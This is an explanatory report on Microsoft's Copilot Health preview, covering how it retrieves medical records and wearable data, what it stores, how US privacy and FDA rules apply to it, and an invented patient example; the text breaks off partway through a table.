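# Copilot Health, Microsoft's AI tool for reading personal medical records

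## What Copilot Health is and how it was released

Copilot Health is a part of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for consumers, where people can ask about their own health. They can also let the assistant use their medical records and readings from a watch or ring. Microsoft announced it on 12 March 2026 and opened a preview to paying subscribers in the United States on 29 May. Users can ask what a lab result means, talk through a symptom, look for trends in sleep or activity, and prepare questions for a doctor. They can also search for doctors by specialty, location, language, gender and accepted insurance. *About Copilot Health*, Microsoft's help page for the product, states that the tool is not meant to diagnose or treat anything and is no substitute for professional advice.

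Users open Copilot Health by tapping "Health" in Copilot, and what they type there stays out of their ordinary Copilot chats. Copilot Health keeps a Health Profile, a short summary of the user's age, sex, medical history and goals, and uses it to shape its answers. For example, Microsoft says it may consider a history of migraines when answering a question about a headache. Users change the profile by typing a request, such as asking it to save the details of a knee replacement. On first use, they can also let Copilot Health go through their earlier Copilot conversations once and choose what to keep.

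The opening screen shows cards that Microsoft calls insights. A card might show a trend in the user's sleep, suggest returning to an earlier conversation, or suggest a small change to try that week. New users mostly see cards on common health topics, and the product becomes more personal as they share more information.

### Scattered records and scarce appointments

An electronic health record is the digital file of visits, diagnoses, medicines and test results that a clinic or hospital keeps on a patient. Patients usually see part of that file through a patient portal, a website or app where the provider posts results and takes messages and bookings. Someone who sees a family doctor in one health system and a cardiologist in another will often have two records and two portals. Neither record is likely to include readings from the patient's wearable (a watch, ring or band that records signals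 such as steps, pulse and sleep), which are normally kept in the device maker's app.

Microsoft's case for the product starts from this scatter. In *Introducing Copilot Health*, Gross, Hames and colleagues (2026) argued that most people have enough information but lack help making sense of it. Their examples include a test result that a patient cannot interpret and a list of questions that a patient forgets once the consultation begins. They wrote that people also go online because of long waits, a shortage of clinicians and uneven access to care, and that Microsoft's consumer products already answer more than 50 million health questions a day. That figure predates Copilot Health and covers all of those products, so it indicates general demand for health answers from computers but does not measure use of Copilot Health.

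An assistant that collects and explains medical records could plausibly help with scattered files and results that patients can't understand. It cannot add appointments, and Gross and colleagues claimed only that a patient who arrives prepared gets more out of the time available.

Copilot Health's explanations come from a language model, an AI system that is trained on text and produces answers word by word. The model can use material that wasn't in its training data, such as a page of blood results, if the software supplies it along with the user's question. It can also make false statements in fluent, confident prose. To make answers more reliable, Microsoft prioritizes information from health organizations in 50 countries, which its clinical team checks against principles from the US National Academy of Medicine. Answers include links to their sources, and some include cards written by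 experts at Harvard Health.

The Decoder noted that the March announcement did not identify the model behind Copilot Health, and guessed that it came from OpenAI. Microsoft did not name a model in the preview announcement or on the help page either. Applying a published test of a particular model to Copilot Health therefore means assuming that the tool uses that model or a similar one, which Microsoft has not confirmed.

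### From waitlist to preview

Ordinary Copilot had health features some months before Copilot Health existed. Microsoft's autumn 2025 update added a health mode, first for US users, according to *Microsoft Rolls Out Copilot Fall Update With Mico Persona and U.S.-First Features*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news. The same update let Copilot keep a lasting memory of what users had told it, as the Health Profile now does for medical details.

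Microsoft launched Copilot Health as a separate product on 12 March 2026, at first only through a waitlist. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft limited it to English-speaking adults in the United States. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft launches Copilot Health to help consumers understand their medical data* (2026) reported on launch day that the company planned to admit more people over time and add other languages.

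Eleven weeks later, on 29 May, Microsoft moved the product into preview. In the announcement, *Copilot Health*, the company wrote that thousands of people had helped to build and test it, linking their records and using it to prepare for appointments. It also cited "thorough safety testing and evaluation" but gave no results. The preview was available only on the web, to people aged 18 and over in the US who subscribed to Microsoft 365 Personal, Family or Premium, the household versions of the company's Office software.

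Microsoft announced no separate fee, so Copilot Health costs the price of one of those subscriptions. Microsoft had not mentioned a subscription in March, and in May it did not say whether early testers without one would keep their access. It is also unclear whether the other members of a Family plan can use the tool, because Microsoft's help page describes a subscriber as eligible when signed in with the account that bought the subscription.

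Work accounts do not qualify for the Copilot Health preview. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Health Preview Raises Privacy and HIPAA Questions* (2026) advised IT managers to treat the preview as a consumer product rather than an organization's clinical system. Microsoft calls it a "direct-to-consumer wellness product", a category that mostly falls outside HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

Microsoft expanded Copilot Health to more devices over the summer, and by mid-August was rolling it out on the web and in the Copilot apps for Windows and iOS. Android users still had no app for it, though Microsoft was working on support for more platforms, regions and languages.

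### The app merger and the status in December 2026

Microsoft then rebuilt the app that housed Copilot Health. It had been running two similarly named apps, the consumer Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot, which gives access to Office files. In August 2026 it began to combine them. According to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft is finally ending the Copilot app mess*, the mobile and web versions were to change from mid-August and the Windows and Mac versions from mid-September. Users' chats and most of their other content moved with them. In late September Microsoft presented a larger all-in-one app with AI coding, always-on agents and full versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint. In *Microsoft unveils all-in-one Copilot app, taking on Anthropic and OpenAI*, Bishop (2026) described the new app as a bid to boost adoption.

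The effect of Microsoft's Copilot app merger on Copilot Health is uncertain. On 14 August, TechRepublic's *Microsoft Merges Copilot Apps as Features Disappear Starting Aug. 18* (2026) reported that Microsoft had warned that the health space might be temporarily unavailable during parts of the rollout. On its support page about the merger, Microsoft warned only that some features might be temporarily unavailable, and did not name them.

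Microsoft does not appear to have dropped Copilot Health on purpose, since the product is on neither of the company's lists of features being retired. The merger page listed Podcasts, Deep Research and Group Chat. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features* covered Group Chat, the experimental Copilot Labs and the removal of the animated character Mico from voice conversations.

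Microsoft's public pages do not show whether Copilot Health came back after the merger, or on which devices. Its last confirmed status is from 15 August 2026, three days before the first accounts moved, when it was a preview for adult US subscribers on the web, Windows and iOS.

Copilot Health was probably still a preview in December 2026, though the evidence is weak. There is no sign of a general release. *Our values in operation*, an undated essay by Microsoft AI's health team, was still online on 1 December and describes the preview as recently opened. This is consistent with a product that is still running, but Microsoft may have left an old text in place. Microsoft's (2026) roundup of new Copilot features on 30 November has no entry for Copilot Health, but the roundup is for organizations that use Microsoft 365 at work, so a consumer health tool would hardly belong there.

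### Promised and delivered features

The March announcement described a fuller product than subscribers received in May. The table follows the main features through Microsoft's three descriptions of them.

| Feature | Announcement, 12 March | Preview, 29 May | Help page, mid-August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wearables | More than 50 devices; Apple Health, Oura and Fitbit named | Apple Health first, others to follow soon | A growing list; only Apple Health named |
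| Medical records | Over 50,000 US hospitals and other providers | Same figure | Same figure, with a warning that some providers are missing |
| Lab tests from Function | Included | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Doctor search | Specialty, location, language, insurance | Gender added | Unchanged |
| Access | US adults, by waitlist | US adults with a household Microsoft 365 subscription | Unchanged |
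| Devices | Not stated | Web | Web, Windows, iOS |

The gap is widest for wearables, although the fall from 50 to one overstates it. Apple Health is an app that gathers readings from the iPhone, the Apple Watch and other makers' products that share data with it, so a single connection can carry data from several devices. The shortfall mainly affects people outside Apple's system. In August, someone with a Fitbit and an Android phone could type questions into the web version, but Microsoft had not specifically confirmed any way to connect the Fitbit.

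After March, Microsoft's descriptions of Copilot Health also stopped mentioning Function, a company that sells laboratory tests directly to consumers. Microsoft did not announce that it had removed the connection, and it may only have left Function out of shorter descriptions. Copilot Health can still receive test results that a hospital or clinic has filed in the medical record.

Microsoft was more consistent in its promise about records, repeating the figure of 50,000 organizations each time. It retrieves the records through HealthEx, an outside company, and 50,000 is the number of organizations that a search of HealthEx's network can reach. The figure doesn't measure how much of any one patient's history a search returns.

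Microsoft says an outside panel of doctors from more than 24 countries advises the company, and that the panel grew from over 230 members in March to over 250 in May. Copilot Health is also certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, which means an independent body has examined how Microsoft builds and governs the service. The certification does not measure how often the answers are right. In the May announcement, Microsoft quoted praise from the National Health Council, an association of patient groups, for "meaningful progress". Microsoft had asked the Council to help shape the product, so the praise is not an independent assessment.

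### Rival products

Microsoft launched Copilot Health as other companies were releasing health AI tools. OpenAI had introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and Anthropic had unveiled Claude for Healthcare the same month, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft launches Copilot Health*. Fierce Healthcare's *Microsoft unveils Copilot Health as an AI health companion for consumers* reported that ChatGPT Health, much like Copilot Health, links a chatbot to a user's medical records and wellness apps. It also reported that Amazon had extended its Health AI assistant to more users. Like Copilot Health, ChatGPT Health was released to testers before a wider public. OpenAI began rolling it out on 23 July to US users, who can connect supported medical records and Apple Health, according to the company's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). By late summer, the two services drew on the same main kinds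 of personal data, but Microsoft still called its version a preview and limited it to subscribers.

### "Medical superintelligence"

Microsoft presents Copilot Health as a step towards what it calls medical superintelligence. Gross and colleagues used the term for health AI that would eventually combine a general physician's breadth of knowledge with a specialist's depth, and wrote that their current work "paves the way" to giving users access to it. The term predates the product and appears in the title of *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), which is about MAI-DxO, a research system in which a language model simulates a panel of doctors working through a case.

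Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, described a more ambitious goal in November 2025 than the launch post does. Becker's Hospital Review's *Microsoft to develop healthcare AI ‘superintelligence’* quoted him as expecting expert-level performance across the whole range of diagnosis, together with strong planning and prediction in working clinics, within "the next few years". His version concerns what a system achieves in practice, while the launch post describes what a system knows. Neither includes a threshold for judging when the goal has been reached, so "superintelligence" works better as a statement of ambition than as a product description.

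Copilot Health as released is much more modest than Microsoft research such as MAI-DxO. Gross and colleagues promised that features drawing on such research would enter the product only after rigorous clinical evaluation and with clear labels. Microsoft is also developing a large AI model for health care with the Mayo Clinic, the US hospital system, and Microsoft AI expects it to improve Copilot Health eventually. Mayo will own the model and will be the first to use it, inside its own hospitals.

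## How records and wearable data reach the assistant

Copilot Health starts out with no access to anyone's medical records. To add them, the user goes through HealthEx, which retrieves records for Microsoft.

### Consent and the identity check

Users first prove their identity, because a clinic must not release records to the wrong person. HealthEx (2026) wrote in its press release on the Microsoft partnership that people verify themselves with biometrics and a government ID, and that setup takes minutes. The check may run through CLEAR, an identity company that runs fast lanes at US airports. CMS's *HealthEx*, a page from the federal agency that runs Medicare, lists both CLEAR and Microsoft Copilot as HealthEx partners.

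The user then gives Copilot Health permission to see their history, which can include lab results, medicines, diagnoses and doctors' notes. They can withdraw that permission later.

HealthEx next searches for records that match the verified identity. Microsoft also lets users look up a clinic or hospital by name and connect it themselves, which helps when the automatic search misses one. Both searches cover the same HealthEx network.

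### Two routes to a record

HealthEx retrieves records in two ways: through direct connections to providers' record systems, and through a national exchange framework called TEFCA.

The direct connections use FHIR, the standard format US health record systems use to exchange data. FHIR divides a record into small labelled items. A blood test result, for example, includes the test's name, value, unit and date, so software can compare results from the same test over several years. An app requests these items from the provider's system, which sends them once the patient has authorized the app.

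Authorizing an app often requires logging in to a patient portal. Flexpa, which runs a similar retrieval service, tells users that some facilities connect automatically and others require a sign-in, with a separate password for each portal. Microsoft does not say whether Copilot Health users must also sign in to portals. If they must, they probably do so when they add a clinic by name.

TEFCA, the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement, is the US government's framework for exchanging health records between national networks. The networks accept common rules, so a request that enters through one can reach providers on another. One of these networks, eHealth Exchange, includes hospitals, pharmacies, regional exchanges and many federal agencies, according to *NC HealthConnex Exchange*, a page from North Carolina's health information authority.

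Patients can use TEFCA through a part of it called Individual Access Services. Epic, a large maker of hospital record software, describes apps that use this service as an alternative to providers' own portals. Before such an app can connect, its developer must agree to follow certain HIPAA privacy and security requirements. The app must also ask for explicit permission before selling patient data.

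Providers on Epic's TEFCA network answer patients' requests in FHIR format. HealthEx can also handle an older format that summarizes the patient's care in one document, according to HLTH's *HealthEx Launches Apple Wallet-Style Platform for Patient Data Control Under TEFCA* (2025). Software must extract the individual results from this document before it can compare them.

HealthEx says it reaches more than 12,000 organizations through TEFCA and over 52,000 through direct FHIR connections. The same hospital can be on both lists, so the two figures shouldn't be added together. In another release, HealthEx said that TEFCA connects it with almost 1,500 hospitals and 34,000 clinics that use Epic's software. One organization can run many clinics, so these counts are hard to compare.

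### The patient's right to a copy

HealthEx can ask for records because US patients have a legal right to copies of them. HIPAA gives patients this right with most providers and insurers, except for some records, such as a therapist's separate psychotherapy notes. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 and the rules made under it also require makers of certified record software to offer a standard connection for patients' apps, and they bar providers and software companies from blocking access without good reason.

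Because of these rules, a hospital does not need a deal with Microsoft for its patients to use their records in Copilot Health. HealthEx's chief executive, Priyanka Agarwal, made a similar point about Epic, saying the TEFCA connection "requires no special partnership".

The right of access does not require a provider to join TEFCA, which is voluntary. A small practice may meet its duty with a portal download or a paper copy, but neither makes the record available to HealthEx's search. Its patients would have to type the important details into Copilot Health themselves.

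### Why some records are missing

Microsoft says records may be missing because the HealthEx network, though extensive, does not include every provider. Another likely cause is that a clinic has an old name or address that does not match the user's verified identity. If a provider requires a portal login, the user may also have skipped it or forgotten the password.

Records from a connected provider can also be incomplete. North Carolina's state exchange, for example, does not accept psychotherapy notes or records covered by 42 CFR Part 2, the federal rules on treatment for drug and alcohol problems, according to NC HIEA's *Clinical Portal Quick Reference Guide*. It is unclear whether HealthEx draws on that exchange, but exclusions like these could leave a whole course of treatment out of a patient's file that looks complete.

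These gaps matter more for an assistant than for a filing system because they are harder to notice. A patient looking through a list of clinics may see that one is missing, but a fluent answer won't show that records are missing unless the software checks for gaps and reports them, and Microsoft doesn't describe any such check.

### Wearables, lab tests and old chats

In its privacy policy for health data, Microsoft gives heart rate and body temperature as examples of wearable data that users can share. By August it had still confirmed only one connection, Apple Health.

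Wearable data probably does not pass through HealthEx. The law firm Epstein Becker Green described HealthEx as the channel for wearable data, hospital records and lab results, but Gross and colleagues mentioned it only as the channel for hospital and clinic records. In late July, HealthEx still planned to add wearable data to its own app later in 2026, according to HIT Consultant's *HealthEx Unveils TEFCA-Accredited HealthEx Wallet & Partners with Sharecare* (2026).

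Results from Function, the consumer testing company, may never reach a doctor's file, so the connection to Function could add results that HealthEx cannot find. The status of that connection is unclear. Microsoft's entry in Medicare's library of health apps lists laboratory results as a data source "when available" and does not mention Function.

It is also unclear whether users can upload files, such as a PDF of test results. Microsoft wrote in its July 2026 privacy statement that people can "upload" health records and wearable data to Copilot Health. The help page describes only connecting a source or typing information in, so Microsoft may have used "upload" to mean connecting a source.

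The last input is information from old Copilot chats, which people can add through a one-time review that Microsoft offers when they first use Copilot Health. Someone who mentioned a penicillin allergy to ordinary Copilot last year could use the review to save it to their Health Profile. Anything they tell ordinary Copilot after the review stays out of the profile unless they repeat it in Copilot Health.

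### From data to answers

Copilot Health answers questions using the user's Health Profile and connected data, which it reads during a conversation. Microsoft warns that the profile is not a formal or complete health record. A medicine can therefore appear in the connected records but not in the profile.

Microsoft has not published how Copilot Health decides which parts of a record to read. HealthEx's connection to Claude, Anthropic's assistant, shows one way to do it. The *HealthEx* page in Anthropic's add-on directory lists separate tools for fetching medicines, lab results, vital signs, allergies, immunizations and diagnoses, and one for searching the whole record. Claude retrieves only a specific portion of the record at a time, according to HLTH's *HealthEx and Anthropic Partner to Bring Personal Health Records Directly to Claude* (2026).

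If Copilot Health works in a similar way, it may not use a relevant fact even when HealthEx has found it. For example, if it fetches only lab results for a question about blood sugar, it will miss a medicine that raises blood sugar. Copilot Health can ask follow-up questions, which give the user a chance to supply the missing information.

Microsoft has not disclosed which language model writes the answers. The Decoder guessed that it was OpenAI's, partly because OpenAI had credited 260 doctors from 60 countries with helping on its health product, which the site found strikingly close to Microsoft's figures. Microsoft reported 230 doctors from 24 countries, so the comparison is weak evidence. OpenAI is still a reasonable guess, given how widely Microsoft has used its models. It cannot be the Mayo Clinic model, which is still in development.

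### Insights, but no documented warnings

Microsoft describes each insight card as an observation, a suggestion or a starting point for a conversation. The cards draw on the Health Profile, earlier conversations and connected data. Tapping a card opens a chat about its topic. Microsoft says in the Medicare entry that Copilot Health can explain and summarize health information and "identify patterns and trends". Microsoft promised in the preview announcement to give guidance on "what is going on and what to do next".

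None of these descriptions amounts to a warning function, which would check new data against set limits and alert the user without being asked. Microsoft mentions no alerts for abnormal results, no limits that would trigger a card and no schedule for checking new readings. The closest it comes is calling insights "proactive" in both the March and May announcements. The opening screen is the only place Microsoft mentions for these cards.

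A card could still point out a worrying trend, but users have no documented reason to expect that, so the absence of a card does not mean their results are normal.

Users can also dismiss cards, and Copilot Health takes this into account when it creates new ones. Someone who keeps dismissing cards about their weight may see fewer of them, even if weight is their main medical problem.

### Medical sources and the doctor search

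Microsoft chooses medical sources using principles from the National Academy of Medicine, a nonprofit that advises on health policy, but does not name the document they come from. The academy published a set of such principles in 2021, under which a credible source is science-based, objective, and transparent and accountable. In May, Microsoft said it draws on thousands of organizations.

This process vets organizations, not individual answers, so an answer can still draw on a reliable page that doesn't apply to a particular patient, or the language model can misstate the page. Microsoft also writes that Copilot Health "prioritizes" these organizations, so it may use others too. The links in each answer show users which source it used.

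The doctor search instead uses directories of health professionals that outside companies supply. Microsoft says it does not share the user's Health Profile or conversations with these companies. In March it called the directories "real-time", but on the help page it says only that the companies update them regularly. It is therefore sensible to call the office to confirm that a doctor still accepts a particular insurance plan. Microsoft does not describe any way to book an appointment or see which doctors have openings.

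### What Copilot Health stores

Microsoft separates what Copilot Health keeps from what it only reads.

| Information | What happens to it | How the user removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Stored for 18 months by default | Delete one conversation or all of them |
| Health Profile | Stored; Microsoft gives no time limit | Ask Copilot Health to delete an item or the whole profile |
| Connected records and wearable data | Read when needed, not stored | Disconnect the source under "Connectors" in settings |
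| Details from a record that come up in a chat | Remain in the conversation after disconnection | Delete that conversation |

If a user asks about a biopsy report and Copilot Health explains it, the explanation becomes part of the stored conversation. Disconnecting the hospital stops Copilot Health from reading the report again but doesn't delete the explanation. Conversations are stored for 18 months by default, so those from the first day of testing in March 2026 are kept until September 2027.

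A button labelled "Delete my health data" removes the user's conversations, profile and connections, and withdraws their consent to further processing. A separate setting turns off personalization and memory. This stops Copilot Health from saving details to the profile, but Microsoft does not say that it also stops Copilot Health from storing conversations.

Deleting data in Copilot Health does not affect the original records, which stay with the clinics, and it may not affect data in HealthEx either. People who connect through HealthEx also get a "wallet", which they can use to share their records with other services. In July 2026, HealthEx launched a web app for the wallet that combines a person's history into a single record, according to Healthcare Innovation's *HealthEx Expands Consumer Health Record Access with Wallet, Sharecare Integration*. Microsoft's deletion instructions do not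 mention the wallet, so anyone who wants to remove everything may also need to check their HealthEx account.

Microsoft encrypts Copilot Health data and stores it separately from ordinary Copilot chats. It says it does not use the data to train AI models or target advertising. According to its privacy statement, however, Microsoft uses prompts in ordinary Copilot to provide relevant advertising, and in some markets it can use conversations to train its models unless the user opts out. Microsoft may therefore handle the data from a question about a lump or a missed period differently depending on whether the user tapped "Health" first.

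Microsoft also warns in its privacy statement that preview products may collect additional data and offer fewer controls than finished ones. It does not say whether this applies to Copilot Health.

### An invented example: a rising blood sugar result

Suppose Ruth, 61, is a patient at three clinics and wears an Apple Watch. Her family doctor has just posted the result of a new HbA1c test, which reflects average blood sugar over about three months. The result is higher than last year's, and she asks Copilot Health why. The table shows what data each source could contribute, not an actual answer from the product.

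| Source | What it contributes | What its absence would hide |
|---|---|---|
| Family clinic | HbA1c of 5.6% in 2024, 5.7% in 2025 and 6.3% in 2026 | The rise itself |
| Heart clinic | A diuretic for blood pressure, taken since 2023, that can raise blood sugar slightly | A possible minor cause |
| Joint clinic | Prednisone, a steroid, taken daily since June 2026 for inflamed knees | The likeliest cause of the recent jump |
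| Apple Watch | A fall from 8,000 to 4,500 steps a day since May | The drop in activity |
| Health Profile | Her age, and a father with type 2 diabetes | Her family risk |
| Outside medical sources | The usual US range for prediabetes, 5.7% to 6.4%; the effect of steroids on blood sugar | The meaning of the numbers |

With all six sources, a good answer would point out that most of the rise came after Ruth started prednisone. It would suggest asking her doctors whether the steroid explains the result and when to repeat the test. It would also tell her not to stop the drug on her own, because stopping steroids suddenly can be dangerous.

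Now suppose that HealthEx does not find the joint clinic. Copilot Health has a result in the prediabetes range, a family history of diabetes and data showing that the woman has been walking much less. It could easily answer that she is gradually developing diabetes and should exercise more. That answer would miss the most likely cause of the result, even though every fact in it would be correct. The clinic's notes would also have explained why she is walking less, and without them Copilot Health could advise her to exercise on inflamed knees.

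If Ruth notices the gap, she can search for the joint clinic by name or type that she takes prednisone. A follow-up question about new medicines would prompt her to mention the prednisone, but Microsoft does not promise that Copilot Health will ask one.

If she later disconnects her medical records, Copilot Health can no longer look up the prednisone prescription. The drug will still appear in this conversation until she deletes the conversation or the storage period ends. It will also still appear in her Health Profile if she asked Copilot Health to save it there.

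## Which privacy and medical-device rules apply

HIPAA protects a patient's test results when her clinic stores them, but it almost certainly doesn't govern what Microsoft does with them when Copilot Health reads them at her request. Consumer protection law and state privacy law apply instead. Whether the software counts as a medical device depends on separate rules.

### Why HIPAA stops at the clinic

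HIPAA binds most doctors, hospitals and pharmacies, along with health insurers and the clearinghouses that process their claims. It also binds their "business associates", the contractors that handle patient data for them. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *The New(ish) Architecture of Consumer Health and Artificial Intelligence*, described this as an entity-based system, because protection depends on who holds the data. A hospital that sends a record to an app at the patient's request must still protect its own copy. The app's developer usually has no HIPAA duties, because it is working for the patient, not the hospital.

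Microsoft relies on this limit when it says that HIPAA does not cover most wellness products like Copilot Health. Dominic King, who leads health at Microsoft AI, said more directly in a briefing before the March launch that HIPAA "is not required" for such a product when people use their own data (Bonifield, *Microsoft's Copilot Health can connect to your medical records and wearables*). That is a fair reading of the law, but HIPAA would apply if a hospital hired Microsoft to run Copilot Health for its patients, because Microsoft would then be the hospital's business associate.

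Ruth loses HIPAA's detailed rules on who may see her data and how to secure it. The Department of Health and Human Services enforces those rules and can fine whoever breaks them. She does not lose a right to sue, because HIPAA only lets patients complain to the department. If she prints a Copilot Health summary and her doctor files it, HIPAA protects the filed copy.

### Federal rules on promises and breaches

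The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive people or treat them unfairly, for example by breaking a privacy promise. In 2023 the online therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million for refunds after the FTC accused it of sharing users' health information with advertisers despite promising to keep it private.

Users cannot sue under the FTC Act, and most FTC cases do not end in refunds. The FTC often settles a first case with an order requiring the company to change the practice, and can seek fines if the company later breaks that order.

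The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule covers companies outside HIPAA that offer personal health records. The rule defines these as electronic records that can draw information from several sources and that exist mainly for the individual's use. Copilot Health probably fits, since it can combine clinic records with wearable readings. Microsoft reads connected records without storing them, but this probably doesn't exempt Copilot Health, because the definition depends on what information the product can draw in.

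A company that discovers a breach of unsecured health data must tell the affected users within 60 days. If the breach affects 500 people or more, the company must tell the FTC at the same time. A breach can be a hack or a company's own unauthorized sharing of data. In the first case under the rule, the drug discount service GoodRx paid a $1.5 million penalty in 2023 for failing to tell users that it had passed their health information to advertisers.

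### What state laws add

The best-known state law in this area is Washington's My Health My Data Act. Its drafters explicitly aimed to protect health data that HIPAA does not cover, according to *The Washington State 'My Health, My Data' Act* (Slater, Lamont and Rice, 2023). Regulators had become more worried about such data after the Supreme Court's 2022 *Dobbs* decision, which ended the constitutional right to abortion.

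The Washington law lets a company collect health data only with consent or as far as necessary to provide what the user asked for. The company needs separate consent to share the data for any other purpose and a signed authorization to sell it. Privacy Security Academy's *The Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) called the right of access "uniquely broad" and noted that the right of deletion has few exceptions. Users can also ask for a list of the outside companies that received their data.

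Both Washington's attorney general and individuals can enforce the *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) because it is tied to the state's consumer protection act. An individual who sues must show a loss of money or property, which is difficult when the harm is embarrassment or worry.

The act covers Washington residents and people whose health data a company collects in Washington. Its definition of collecting includes processing, so Microsoft, which has its headquarters there, might owe the same duties to users in other states. No court has yet confirmed this reading.

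Nevada has a similar law, but only its attorney general can enforce it. California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act treats the makers of some consumer software that stores medical information as health providers. If the act covers Copilot Health, California users would have one of the stronger remedies available.

| Law | Who can enforce it | What a Copilot Health user could obtain |
|---|---|---|
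| HIPAA | Federal health department, state attorneys general | An investigation of a clinic or insurer, but not of Microsoft |
| FTC Act | FTC | An order against the company; sometimes a refund |
| Health Breach Notification Rule | FTC | Notice of a breach within 60 days of its discovery |
| Washington's My Health My Data Act | State attorney general, individuals | Access, deletion, a list of recipients; damages for financial loss |
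| Nevada's health data law | State attorney general | Access, deletion, a list of recipients |
| California's medical confidentiality act, if it applies | State authorities, individuals | $1,000 after a negligent release, without proof of harm |

Microsoft's *U.S. State Data Privacy Laws Notice* offers people in every state the basic rights to see, correct and delete their personal data. Microsoft reported receiving about 1.1 million deletion requests from Californians in 2025, across all its products, and complying at least partly with all but five. A user whose request fails can appeal to Microsoft and then complain to a state attorney general.

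These laws work less well when a record contains information about someone else. Ruth's Health Profile includes her father's diabetes, and he never agreed to share it. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that consent rules often assume data concerns only one person, while medical records can reveal facts, including genetic ones, about relatives.

### Court demands for health data

Microsoft's *Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy* reserves the company's right to disclose health data to government agencies when it believes that the law or a valid legal demand requires it. Microsoft's promises about advertising, training and sale don't limit these disclosures. HIPAA would not fully prevent them either, since it lets hospitals answer court orders and some subpoenas. But a conversation with Copilot Health probably lacks the legal privilege that keeps many confidential exchanges with a doctor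 out of court.

Stored conversations are the most exposed part of Copilot Health. Microsoft reads connected records only when it needs them, and an investigator can request those records from the clinic. The conversations may contain information that no clinic has, such as a question about a late period or about drinking during pregnancy.

Deleting a conversation reduces what Microsoft can hand over later, but a court can order a company to stop deleting. In May 2025 a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted, as possible evidence in The New York Times's copyright lawsuit. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended in September 2025.

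### Microsoft's promises and its general policies

Microsoft makes narrow promises about Copilot Health on the help page and reserves wider rights in general policies that also cover its other consumer products. The two don't necessarily conflict, since a company can hold one product to a stricter standard, but they leave some gaps.

| Promise for Copilot Health | Wider wording in the general policies | What remains possible |
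|---|---|---|
| No use of health data to train AI models | Product improvement and research, including research on machine learning | Using conversations to test or fix the product |
| No advertising profile, targeted ads or marketing | Advertising with the user's choice or consent | Nothing, unless Microsoft changes the promise |
| No sale to third parties such as insurers or employers | No sale of personal data, but transfers in a merger or sale of a business | A new owner receiving the data |
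| No sharing of conversations with ordinary Copilot | Access for Microsoft's subsidiaries and affiliates | Access by other parts of the company |

The last gap may be smaller in practice than it looks. In a list dated July 2023, Microsoft named LinkedIn and GitHub among the affiliates with which it may share health data covered by the Washington law. The list predates Copilot Health and is not evidence that either company receives data from the tool.

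The FTC could enforce all four promises because investigators can check whether Microsoft trained a model on health conversations or used them to choose ads. They can also check its statements about encryption and deletion. State attorneys general have similar powers under their own consumer laws. A phrase like "industry leading safeguards" would be much harder to enforce because it's unclear what would violate it.

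### The critics' case and Microsoft's reply

Privacy campaigners argue that a company's promises are a poor replacement for legal duties. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, unrelated to the record software company Epic), made this case against ChatGPT Health in January 2026. In EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026), she called the loss of HIPAA protection "dangerous" and said that OpenAI was bound only by its own promises and could change its terms at any time. Her argument applies equally to Microsoft. In Harvard Law Today's *Does HIPAA protect what you tell ChatGPT?* (2026), Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen also warned of new risks from sharing records with AI.

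Microsoft's reply relies partly on its reputation. In Axios' *Microsoft previews Copilot Health AI tool* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman called Microsoft "a trusted brand" and cited its long experience with sensitive health data. King was more concrete at the March briefing. He said Microsoft wanted to meet the best standards and would announce its position on "HIPAA controls". He did not explain the term, and neither the May announcement nor the help page mentions such controls.

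Some companies argue that patients gain protection when HIPAA no longer covers their data. b.well's *The Higher Floor* makes that argument, but b.well sells connections between patients and their records, so it has a financial interest in that conclusion. The argument has some merit, because a Washington resident can demand that Microsoft delete health data, a right that HIPAA doesn't give patients against a hospital.

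The FTC has long held that a company can't quietly apply weaker privacy terms to data it has already collected. Washington State's limits on collection apply whatever a company promises, and if regulators read them strictly, those limits could forbid training on health data without consent. Geoghegan therefore overstated her case in saying that only promises bind these companies. But she is right that promises are a weak protection, because Microsoft could drop one for future data after giving clear notice, and users in states without a strong health privacy law would have little recourse except to leave.

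### Where the FDA draws the line

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for use in diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. To judge intent, the agency considers how the maker advertises and designs the product, along with any disclaimer. It assesses each function separately, so one feature of an app can be a device even if the rest is not.

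The 21st Century Cures Act, which also opened up patients' access to records, removed some software from the FDA's control. It excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease, and software that stores or displays lab results but isn't meant to interpret them. It also excluded decision-support software that makes recommendations to health professionals who can check the reasoning for themselves, but this exclusion doesn't cover advice to patients.

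The FDA revised its guidance on wellness products and decision support in January 2026. It became more lenient about decision-support software that gives a doctor a single recommendation, but it did not extend the exclusion from medical-device regulation to software for patients. Marty Makary, the commissioner at the time, said products that only provide information would not need FDA regulation.

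The change for wellness products was larger. In July 2025 the FDA had warned WHOOP, a fitness band maker, that its blood pressure feature was an unauthorized medical device, although WHOOP described it as a wellness feature. Under the revised guidance, a wearable may estimate blood pressure for wellness purposes if it meets certain conditions. It may also notify users that a reading is outside the usual range and that seeing a health professional could help. The notification can't name a disease, describe the reading as a sign of illness or recommend treatment.

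An older FDA policy on apps is probably more important for Copilot Health. Under it, the agency chooses not to regulate some low-risk functions that might legally count as medical devices. One example is software that uses a checklist of common symptoms to suggest possible conditions and advise when to see a doctor. The FDA had simple checklists in mind, and a language model that has read someone's medical file can do much more. The FDA can also change the policy, since it is not a legal exemption.

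### Testing "not intended to diagnose"

The FDA has its own test for what counts as a wellness product, so Microsoft's wellness label does not bind it. The table applies the FDA's published policies to invented examples of answers Ruth might receive. The FDA has not ruled on these examples.

| Function | Possible answer to Ruth | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a test | "HbA1c reflects your average blood sugar over about three months." | General education, so not a device function |
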